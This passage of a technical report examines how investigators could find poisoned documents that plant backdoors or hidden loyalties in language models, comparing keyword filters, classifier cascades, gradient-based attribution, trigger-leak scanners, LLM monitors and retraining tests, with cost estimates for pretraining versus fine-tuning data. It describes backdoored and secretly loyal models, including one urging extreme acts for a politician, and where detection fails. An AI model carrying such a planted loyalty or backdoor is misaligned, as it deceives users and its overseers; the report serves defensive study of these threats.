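Since *r*₂ can't exceed 1, the cascade's recall can't exceed the filter's. If the filter passes on 60% of the 250 poisoned documents, the reader gets 150. With 95% recall, it would find about 142 of them. Even a perfect reader would miss the other 100, however much the searcher spent on the second stage.

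The first filter should be lenient, because the reader is there to remove false alarms. Passing 10% of documents instead of 1% would raise the total to about 12,500 GPU-hours, a ninth of the full scan. The searcher could also combine several filters that need little compute, such as a phrase list, a classifier and a check for unusual groups of near-copies, and pass on any document that at least one flags. If the reader wrongly flagged 0.1% of 100 million clean documents, people would still have 100,000 false alarms to check.

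### Filters that developers have run on whole corpora

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a cascade to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their pretraining data had 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens. The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.42% of the documents. The second stage was a small classifier that read the flagged documents and could clear them.

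The full cascade took 0.83% as many operations as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. About two thirds of those operations came from using a larger language model to label and write examples for the classifier, and less than a third from running the classifier on the corpus. The filter took a larger share of GPU time. It ran for about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. The keyword search ran on ordinary processors, so some of the GPUs may have been idle. Either way, a count of operations can greatly understate how long a scan will occupy a cluster.

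In tests, the keyword list had 98% recall. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another, even though more than a third of the documents in these sets were on the unwanted topic. Based on the published figures, the list wrongly flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the second set, because many were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged.

The 98% recall is less certain for ordinary web pages. The unwanted documents in the tests were scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that a language model had labelled. The team chose those web pages from documents that the keyword list had flagged, so the test could not show how many relevant pages the list missed.

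The filters still reduced the model's unwanted knowledge. On a test of that knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%. A model trained without any of the documents flagged by the keyword list scored 39.9%. When the team used the classifier to approve some of the flagged documents for the second stage of training, the score was 41.2%. This small difference fits the rule that a second check reduces false alarms but can also let more unwanted documents through.

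At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 with written instructions, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so they used the smaller model.

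Chen and colleagues also tried a cascade in which Sonnet rechecked what the smaller model had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest the cascade failed because real documents differed from the test documents, which a language model had written. The smaller model alone worked better. It lowered the harmful-knowledge score from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would score 25%) and caused no significant drop on tests of useful knowledge.

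### Why a known topic is easier to filter

Both teams knew what they were looking for. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers on the unwanted topic and used them to choose keywords, train the classifier and measure recall. In another of their methods, Chen and colleagues trained a model on harmful text and flagged documents that became more predictable to it, which also requires examples. Someone running a blind scan for poison has no such collection and can only write examples of attacks they can imagine.

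The unwanted topic is also visible in the text. A paper on virus genetics contains technical terms whatever its author intended, and most such authors have no reason to hide the subject. A poisoned document may contain no revealing terms, because planted praise can read exactly like sincere praise.

A topic filter can also miss more documents than a poison filter and still work. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the model to learn less about a subject, and removing most of the relevant text was enough. Preventing a backdoor can require removing almost every poisoned document.

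A topic filter can delete some harmless documents without doing much damage to the model. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their pretraining data with no loss of unrelated abilities. But an investigator who wants proof of poisoning has to check the flagged documents, not just delete them. These studies show that developers can afford to scan a whole corpus, but the error rates they report are a poor guide to how accurate a search for unknown poison would be.

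### When the learned text is not in the corpus

Even if a searcher knows a backdoor's exact trigger phrase and the model's response to it, the training data may contain neither. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when the corpus contained neither. They presented this as a way for a dataset's owner to find out whether someone else had trained a model on it.

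The team trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, which is under 500,000 tokens for the largest model, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The team checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely tokens at that step. The chance that the largest model would match the response so well without having trained on the poison was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Standard benchmarks showed no significant loss of ability.

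The experiment tested something narrower than a hidden loyalty. The secrets were random token sequences with responses of one to five tokens, and a model would not normally produce a token just because it was among the 20 most likely. The team also assumed that the dataset owner knew the model's architecture and how it split text into tokens. Nobody has shown that the same approach could make a large model favour a company.

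But it does limit what an exact-string search can rule out. An auditor who looked up the secret prompt or response in a complete index of the training data would get zero matches, even though the data had taught the model both. A search for duplicates might find the poisoned documents, because the team repeated each one several times. But to connect them to the secret, the auditor would need a method that measures how documents affect the model, such as the gradient methods used in training-data attribution.

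## Tracing a behaviour back to the documents that caused it

Training-data attribution scores documents by their effect on a model rather than by their text. It requires the model's parameters, its training data and an example of the behaviour.

### Turning the behaviour into a query

The query is an example of the behaviour, usually a prompt with a completion that shows it. The attribution method then searches for documents that made the completion more probable. If the investigator knows a backdoor's trigger, the query can be a prompt containing the trigger, followed by the planted response.

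For favouritism, a single sentence of praise makes a poor query. A claim that pilots prefer Boeing would lead to documents about pilots, aircraft and Boeing in general, along with any that taught the preference. Most of this cancels out if the tracer uses two completions that are identical except for the entity named, as in Graf and colleagues' test. With *A* as the suspected principal and *B* as a comparable rival, the quantity to trace is:

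*f* = ln *p*(completion naming *A*) − ln *p*(completion naming *B*)

A document that makes both completions more probable by the same factor has no effect on *f*. Averaging *f* over several dozen pairs, each giving a different reason for the preference, makes the result depend less on any one phrasing.

This doesn't cancel everything, because a document that often mentions *A* may make its name more probable in any sentence. So the tracer also needs control queries that name the same entities in neutral contexts. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used such controls to trace the influence of Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, and 90 unrelated questions about the same entities, such as how many stores the supermarket has. If the edits had taught the model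 specifically about animal welfare, they would rank highly only for the welfare questions.

Some behaviours have no fixed completion, such as subtly steering a user towards a decision that benefits the principal. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a query for these. The tracer generates several answers to the same prompt and has a language model rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The query then weights each answer by its rating relative to the others. Researchers have used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Removing the examples they traced reduced the problem at least as much as filtering with the WildGuard safety classifier.

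### Text that backdoored models leak

If the trigger is unknown, investigators may be able to find it in the model's output. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The team trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small open model, to respond to a five-token trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. They then gave each copy only the marker that opens a user's turn and had it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.

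This produced 6,120 outputs, which the team matched to the most similar training examples. Among close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

The team built a scanner that collects recurring fragments from such outputs and checks which ones affect the model as a trigger would. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft, where the researchers work, reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. It requires access to the model's weights, works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

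An investigator could search an exact-string index for the leaked fragments and find the documents that contain them. But Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the model had learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, so they did not show that poison from pretraining leaks in the same way. A model that trained once on each of 250 poisoned documents among 10 trillion tokens has had much less opportunity to memorise them.

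Leaks may also be rare when the trigger is a topic or tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was about Harry Potter, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. At the same rate, 6,120 outputs would include about 12 such clues, and someone who didn't already suspect Harry Potter would have little reason to notice them. Planted praise would be just as hard to spot, since clean models also produce praise of well-known companies.

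### How an influence score works

Attribution methods compare how training on a document changes the model's parameters with the change that would make the query's completion more probable. They use the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient of a document, *g*(document), gives, for each parameter, how fast the document's loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The gradient of the query, *g*(query), is the same for the query's loss. For the paired query above, the loss is −*f*.

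A small training step on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the step has size η, the query's loss changes by approximately:

−η × *g*(query)ᵀ *g*(document)

The dot product of the two gradients multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. If it is positive, training on the document makes the queried behaviour more likely.

This describes a single step, but the tracer wants to know how the finished model would differ without the document. That also depends on the rest of the training data, which may reinforce the document's effect or undo it. Influence functions estimate this with the Hessian, *H*, a table that records how each entry of the gradient of the total training loss changes as each parameter changes. If the model has reached a minimum of its loss, giving a document slightly more weight ε moves that minimum by −ε*H*⁻¹*g*(document).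 The influence score is therefore:

score = *g*(query)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

A model with two parameters shows why *H* matters. Suppose the first parameter affects almost every document in the corpus, so its entry in *H* is 100, while the second affects only a few, so its entry is 1. The query's gradient is (1, 1), the first document's is (10, 0), and the second document's is (0, 1). Without *H*, the documents score 10 and 1. Dividing by the entries in *H* changes the scores to 0.1 and 1. The rest of the corpus tightly constrains the first parameter, so the first document can hardly change it despite having the larger gradient.

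A real model is far too large for this calculation. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, and the gradients of all 10 billion documents in the example corpus would take up 160 exabytes. The Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients, often by random projection, which makes each list of numbers much shorter while roughly preserving the dot products between lists. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses them further by exploiting repeated structure within each gradient. The table compares four methods.

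| Method | Gradients | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Multiplies them directly and adds up the results over several saved checkpoints | Dropped |
| TRAK | Compresses them by random projection | Approximated from the compressed training gradients |
| LoGra | Projects the two sides of each layer's gradient separately, which needs much smaller projection tables | Approximated in the same way, one layer at a time |
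| LoRIF | Projects them like LoGra, then stores each layer's result as the product of a few short lists | Reduced to its strongest directions, plus a constant |

These shortcuts make the scores less accurate. Quirke and colleagues compared predictions from four methods with the results of retraining GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on different parts of a fine-tuning set. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put all the outcomes in the right order:

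- MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of training, scored 0.98.
- SOURCE, which uses a small number of checkpoints, scored 0.39.
- EK-FAC, which uses only the final model but doesn't compress its gradients, scored 0.26.
- TrackStar, which uses the final model and compressed gradients, scored 0.18.

To get MAGIC's accuracy, the tracer has to repeat the training run while saving its intermediate states. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run, but hardly for pretraining a frontier model.

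### Searches over pretraining data

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), was the first study to search the full pretraining corpus of a model with billions of parameters. Earlier studies of models this large had searched only small samples of the data, for fewer than 100 outputs. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, then used their own method, TrackStar, to trace about 5,400 facts through the entire corpus.

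They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard text-search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top 10 results for 84.5% of the facts, while TrackStar did so for 51.5%. But when the team trained the model for one more step on each method's top passages, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

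The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most influence the model's answer. When the team asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, and it probably helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia. Similarly, tracing a model's favouritism towards a company may lead to ordinary text that links the company with words such as "reliable", even if planted praise also contributed. If the poison names the company, a text search for that name is probably a better way to find the poison.

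TrackStar's compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, the example corpus would need about 2.4 petabytes. Computing the gradients is also expensive, because it involves nearly everything done in training except updating the parameters. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a pass over the example corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 333,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at $3 per hour. This is three times the minimum cost of having a model of the same size read the corpus.

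More recent work has extended attribution to larger models but not to larger pretraining corpora. Li and colleagues used LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The most accurate version used 1.3 tebibytes of storage and processed 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Its top results raised the probability of the model's answers about twice as much as LoGra's did, while using less storage. At the same storage per document, the example corpus would need almost 4 petabytes. The team leaves testing at pretraining scale to future work.

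Attribution sometimes beats text search. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues tested it on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. For fact tracing, they paraphrased text so that methods could not succeed just by matching words. BM25 lost to gradient methods on that task, though it beats them in some other published tests of fact tracing. No method was best at all three tasks. BM25's success at finding poison would similarly depend on whether the poison shares distinctive words with the query.

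### A million examples in an hour

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, greatly reduced the compute needed for attribution on fine-tuning data. They simplified LoRIF by dropping the Hessian and computing gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers. Using a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, 10 billion documents of similar length would take about 87,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $260,000 at $3 per hour.

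To test whether the method could trace a behaviour to its source, the team used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on code with security flaws. Both models had become harmful in conversations unrelated to code. The team used clearly harmful answers from each model as queries to score 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. If the method worked, the insecure examples should score higher. The AUC was 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

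This is an impressive result, because nothing in the code examples resembles the harmful answers. But it is not accurate enough to search a whole corpus. If scores for poisoned and clean documents both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the false-positive rate at 50% recall is:

1 − Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For an AUC of 0.865, the false-positive rate is about 6%, or 600 million clean documents in the example corpus. For an AUC of 0.604, it is about 35%. Even with the better AUC, a threshold strict enough to cut the false-positive rate to 1 in 1 million would reduce recall to about 0.07%, so the search would probably find none of the 250 poisoned documents. These figures are rough, because real scores may not follow normal distributions and insecure code would be easier to distinguish from most web pages than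 from secure code.

Reddy and colleagues also measured the speed on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but the higher AUC on the much larger models that showed the behaviour. When they scored the code with versions of those larger models from before the insecure-code training, the AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. It also fell to 0.247 when they used the fine-tuned Qwen model to trace harmful answers from the fine-tuned Mistral model. A tracer may therefore have to compute gradients on the affected model itself. If GPU time rises in proportion to model size, a 24-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 million GPU-hours for the example corpus.

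A small model did help with the broader task of making a fine-tuning set safer. The team used the 0.6-billion-parameter model to remove the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. In a Llama model, the success rate of one type of attack on the model's safety training fell from 38% to 30%, while removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe left it at 39%. But the same cut would remove 2 billion documents from the example corpus without showing which of them were poisoned.

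### When many documents teach the same thing

An influence score estimates the effect of removing one document, which is a problem if hundreds of documents cause the same behaviour. A backdoor that works with 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly work with 249, so removing any one of them has almost no effect, even though together they are the entire cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor's success rate after *n* poisoned documents is 1 − e^(−*n*/50). With 250 documents, the rate is 99.3%. Removing one document lowers it by 0.014 percentage points, and adding up this effect for all 250 gives 3.4 points. Removing all 250 together would lower it by 99.3 points. Attribution methods usually assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' individual effects, so here they would underestimate the group's effect by a factor of almost 30.

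Even measuring such small effects is hard. To test LoRIF's predictions, Li and colleagues removed single examples from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 with 50 random seeds for each removal. The predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.40. A single document in the example corpus would make up a share of the data about 10 million times smaller than one example in that set.

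Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and measured the share of a fact's *N* documents that appeared among a method's top *N* results. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. When they added irrelevant documents phrased like the query, TRAK's score fell to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive words.

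The team traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few tokens in each document state the fact, so averaging scores over the whole document dilutes their contribution. Scoring each document by its 10 highest-scoring tokens helped. The same change could also help with short comments planted on long pages.

As with other filters, judging documents in groups can help, for example by summing the scores of all comments from one account or all copies of one article. The total still assumes that individual effects add up. It can help decide which group to investigate first, but measuring the group's effect requires training a model without it.

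*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of misleading document scores. Coalson and colleagues had used EK-FAC to trace a 160-million-parameter model's toxic output to its training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing 50% reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents scored highly because they shared common words with the queries, or because they contained a few unusual tokens in otherwise harmless text. When the researchers targeted small clusters of high-scoring tokens instead of whole documents, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

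### When the model learned the behaviour long ago

Most large-scale methods compute gradients on the finished model. If the model learned something early in training and now predicts it confidently, further examples of it produce only small gradients. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for facts that appeared more than 10,000 times in the corpus. The passages that taught the model these facts may no longer have much effect on it.

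The usual training loss contributes to this. For a token with probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*. Yu and colleagues compared it with another measure, −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and showed that the two gradients are related by:

gradient of usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of alternative loss

If the model gives a token a probability of 99%, the usual gradient is a hundredth as large as the alternative one. The tokens that contain what the model has learned can therefore count for less than tokens to which it still gives lower probabilities.

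Switching to the alternative measure requires no extra checkpoints. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share of documents found was 0.01 with the usual loss and all tokens. Keeping only the top 10 tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The new loss also helped on an existing set of real facts. When the team removed TRAK's top results and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% under the original method. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference there. All of these tests used fine-tuning and single-token answers, so they don't show how well the changes would work for favouritism spread across whole sentences.

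Another solution is to compute gradients on a saved checkpoint from when the model was still learning the behaviour. Running the query on each checkpoint shows when that was. If the preference appeared suddenly and the developer recorded the order of the training data, the tracer can concentrate on the documents the model had just trained on. If the poison was scattered throughout the corpus, the timing helps choose a good checkpoint but barely narrows the list of documents. Each extra checkpoint also requires another full gradient computation. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can't use these methods on the pretraining of models such as Llama and Qwen, because only the final checkpoints are available.

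### Ranking a shortlist

Attribution is much more practical after a text search has narrowed the corpus. Suppose again that 2 million documents mention a suspected principal and include all 250 poisoned ones. Computing gradients for these documents on a 24-billion-parameter model would take about 700 GPU-hours, at the speed Reddy and colleagues reached and with the same allowance for model size. That is little enough compute that the tracer could use several checkpoints or less compression.

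With an AUC of 0.865 and the same assumptions as before, a threshold with 50% recall would leave about 125 poisoned documents and 120,000 clean ones. About one in 950 would be poisoned, up from one in 8,000, so a high score would still not be proof of poisoning. But a language model could read all the remaining documents cheaply, and people could look for shared wording or origins among the ones it flagged.

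The text search has to be broad, because ranking can't recover poisoned documents that the search missed. The tracer can partly guard against this by also scoring a random sample of documents from outside the shortlist. If some of them score as highly as the best shortlisted documents, the search terms may be too narrow.

### Tracing a campaign on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia edits are the closest real case to planted favouritism. The advocates had made 125 edits to 115 pages. Brazilek and colleagues describe the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules, but deliberately focused on animal welfare. They first paired 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles and ranked them with TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about animal welfare, the edited sections took 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same entities, they took 52%, about what chance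 would give.

They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 edited sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages and traced the same questions with MAGIC, repeating this with five random seeds. In every run, the 10 most influential documents for animal-welfare questions were all edits, compared with four to six of the top 10 for the other questions. The exact ranking of the edits varied between runs, so the evidence is stronger for the edits as a group than for any one of them.

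The control questions worked as intended, but the search was much easier than a real trace. Half of the candidates were edits, and the researchers already knew which ones. The unrelated passages contained no animal-welfare text by other people, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of its topic. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

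### Retraining with and without the suspected documents

The most direct way to confirm that a set of documents causes a behaviour is to train one model with them and another without them, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the remaining data. The researcher should replace the removed documents with clean ones of similar length so that both models train on the same amount of text. Both models should then be tested on the original query and on new questions that weren't used in the search.

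The comparison also needs a suitable control. When Quirke and colleagues removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC had ranked as most important for a model's knowledge of biological hazards, the model's loss on a test of that knowledge rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. For favouritism, random documents would be too weak a control, because removing almost any praise of a company could reduce the model's preference for it. A third model should therefore be trained without an equal amount of ordinary praise for the same company. If its preference falls just as much, the suspected documents have no more effect than ordinary praise.

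This is affordable with a small model. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 GPU-hours by the usual formula. Training all three versions with five random seeds each would take about 1,250 GPU-hours, or less than $4,000 at $3 per hour. If preference scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is small enough to clearly detect a 10-point shift but not a 3-point one.

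If the smaller corpus contained all 250 suspected documents, the poison rate would be 500 times as high as in the example corpus. That matters little for a backdoor that depends on the number of documents, but it could greatly exaggerate an effect that depends on their share of the data. The researcher can repeat the test with fewer of the documents or more clean text to see how quickly the effect fades.

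If removing the documents makes no difference, they may still be poison. The small model may be unable to learn a behaviour that a larger one can, as with Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, which was far weaker in the smallest model. The search may also have missed enough of the documents to produce the same behaviour. A developer who saved checkpoints of the affected model can run a more realistic test by resuming training from one that predates the behaviour, with and without the suspected documents.

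## Fine-tuning sets and pretraining corpora as places to search

Fine-tuning sets are thousands of times smaller than pretraining corpora, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a much larger share of the fine-tuning set. Researchers also implanted the first secret loyalties built for study through fine-tuning data. Someone who suspects that a model favours a principal has to decide which data to search first, and the choice depends on both who could have planted the poison and how hard it is to find.

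### A loyalty implanted by fine-tuning

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, the model encouraged extreme acts on behalf of one politician in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger this behavior. When the conversation was about that politician but the user did not hold extreme views, it did so at most 2.5% of the time.

The loyalty training file contained 60,237 conversations, about 65% of them poisoned. The researchers also taught the 7-billion-parameter model a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and it gave that reply every time after 896 examples. The loyalty file was 67 times as large. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, which is plausible because the model had to judge both the user's views and who would benefit from them. But they did not train on smaller files, so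 the minimum number of conversations needed to teach the loyalty is unknown.

They also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data with 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poison. They lowered the share by adding clean conversations and kept the number of exposures at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant test conversations, and the differences are small enough to be noise. Roughly quadrupling the clean data therefore did little to weaken the loyalty. Because the number of exposures stayed the same, the experiment does not show whether 5,000 or 500 would have been enough.

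Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, found that a planted sentiment towards an entity varied with the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, and that it survived the data filters they tested. Both results may be right, because the loyalty, like a backdoor, depended on a condition that clean examples rarely meet.

Questioning the finished models rarely exposed the loyalty. The fixed prompts that Lamerton and Roger tried never exposed it without the politician's name, even those describing the kind of conversation that would bring out the behaviour. With the name, 3% to 6% of attempts succeeded on the three main models, and fewer than 1% on the models trained with diluted poison.

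Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model, did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until the researchers gave it both the name and the condition. Even then, the results were hard to interpret. The smallest Qwen model gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations before any loyalty training, probably because it helped with many kinds of extreme requests.

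### What a monitor found in the training data

Reading the data worked better. The researchers took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalty or politics. The table lists how many conversations got the top rating.

| Poison share | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Top ratings | Poisoned | Clean |
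|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The monitor gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, so its precision fell mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find.

Across the three samples, the monitor wrongly flagged 6 of about 278 clean conversations, a false-positive rate of about 2%. It caught 9 of about 22 poisoned ones, a recall of about 41%. Both figures are rough, and with only six false alarms, the true false-positive rate could be about 1% to 5%.

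In the example corpus of 10 billion documents, a monitor with these error rates would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents along with more than 200 million clean ones. Checking them all would take one person about 1,800 working years at one document a minute. If 250 of the 939,343 examples in the public fine-tuning set Tulu 3 were poisoned, the same monitor would flag about 100 of them and 20,000 clean ones. One person could check those in about two months, and about one in 200 would be poisoned.

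These estimates are too optimistic for poisoned data that teaches favouritism. The poisoned conversations in this study encouraged political violence, which almost any reader would find alarming, but an answer that recommends one company's products over another's would probably get a low rating. A searcher would have to prompt the monitor with a more specific question, such as whether the answer favours an entity without a good reason, and then measure the error rates again.

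### Preferences that the text does not mention

Fine-tuning data can also change a model's preferences without mentioning them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything other than numbers. After training on the remaining lists, a student model names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

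One proposed explanation is that a model uses many of the same parameters to predict numbers and to name animals. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. As the student learns to imitate those picks, the changes to its parameters also move its other answers towards the teacher's. This would explain why, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the teacher and student in these experiments had to share a base model. In a model with different parameters, learning the same numbers would have different side effects. Nief and colleagues also cite a study that eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which teacher and student disagreed.

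If a teacher model were instructed to prefer cats and then wrote lists of numbers for a fine-tuning set, a search for the word "cat" would find nothing, and neither would a person or language model reading the lists. The evidence of the preference is in small differences between the numbers the teacher picked and those it would have picked without the instruction. To see these differences, a searcher would need to know which model wrote the lists and have access to it.

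It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory, and Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of all the model's parameters. The effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in about 13% without those instructions, compared with 9% before training.

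Other researchers disagree about what the LoRA result means. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions a second group that also found the effect only with adapters, but considers this part of how it works rather than an artefact. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new fine-tuning tasks tested, again with adapters. It also presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the model worse at the task, so such data may eventually be detectable.

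Reinforcement learning data can carry a preference in an even less visible form. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student acquired the preference through the scores. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. They detected no transfer from judges that had acquired the same preference from other data or were built on a different model. A searcher who saved only the text from this run would not have the scores that carried the preference.

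All these experiments used mild preferences, often for animals, and none shows that a model can pick up a strategic loyalty this way. But they are reason enough not to declare a fine-tuning set clean just because nobody can see anything wrong with it.

### The two stages compared

The table compares the example corpus with fine-tuning sets of the sizes described above. The cost of reading assumes an 8-billion-parameter model running at the same speed as in the earlier corpus estimate, and a fine-tuning set of 1 million examples with 1,000 tokens each.

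| | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 10 billion documents | 60,000 to 1 million |
| Likely poison share | 1 in 40 million for 250 documents | 1 in 4,000 for 250 examples in a set of 1 million; several per cent for an openly taught loyalty |
| Who can insert data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Mostly staff, contractors and the models they use |
| Records of origin | Web address and date, often without an identifiable author | Supplier, writer or generating model, if the developer kept a record |
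| Cost of reading everything | 111,000 GPU-hours | 11 GPU-hours |
| How readable the poison is | Gibberish stands out, but planted praise looks like ordinary praise | Openly disloyal conversations stand out, but text from a biased model may look normal |
| How much of the effect reaches the deployed model | Later training may remove much of it | Less training follows, so more is likely to remain |

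The difference in cost allows more thorough searches of a fine-tuning set. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens for one of the strongest commercial models, reading the whole fine-tuning set would cost $10,000, and reading the example corpus would cost $100 million. A developer could ask a strong model several questions about every fine-tuning example. People could also read the whole set. At one example a minute, a team of eight or nine would finish in a year, whereas the corpus would take one person 83,000 years. Gradient methods are practical too, since Reddy and colleagues processed nearly a million examples in an hour.

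Confirming a suspicion by retraining is also much cheaper for a fine-tuning set than for a pretraining corpus. By the usual formula, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 420 GPU-hours, or $1,250 at $3 per hour. If the data came from 20 suppliers, the developer could repeat the fine-tuning 20 times for about $25,000, leaving out a different supplier's data each time, and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Pretraining the same model once on the example corpus would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or $12.5 million.

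The same filter is also a bigger obstacle to someone poisoning a small set than a large one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poison, so an attacker has to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to survive. In their training run of 100 trillion tokens, the planted text would still be only 0.00029% of the total. In the example corpus, 250,000 documents would be 0.0025%. In a fine-tuning set of 1 million examples, they would make up a quarter, which even a casual reader would notice. The calculation assumes that the attacker's data has to pass through the filter, which someone working inside the company may be able to avoid.

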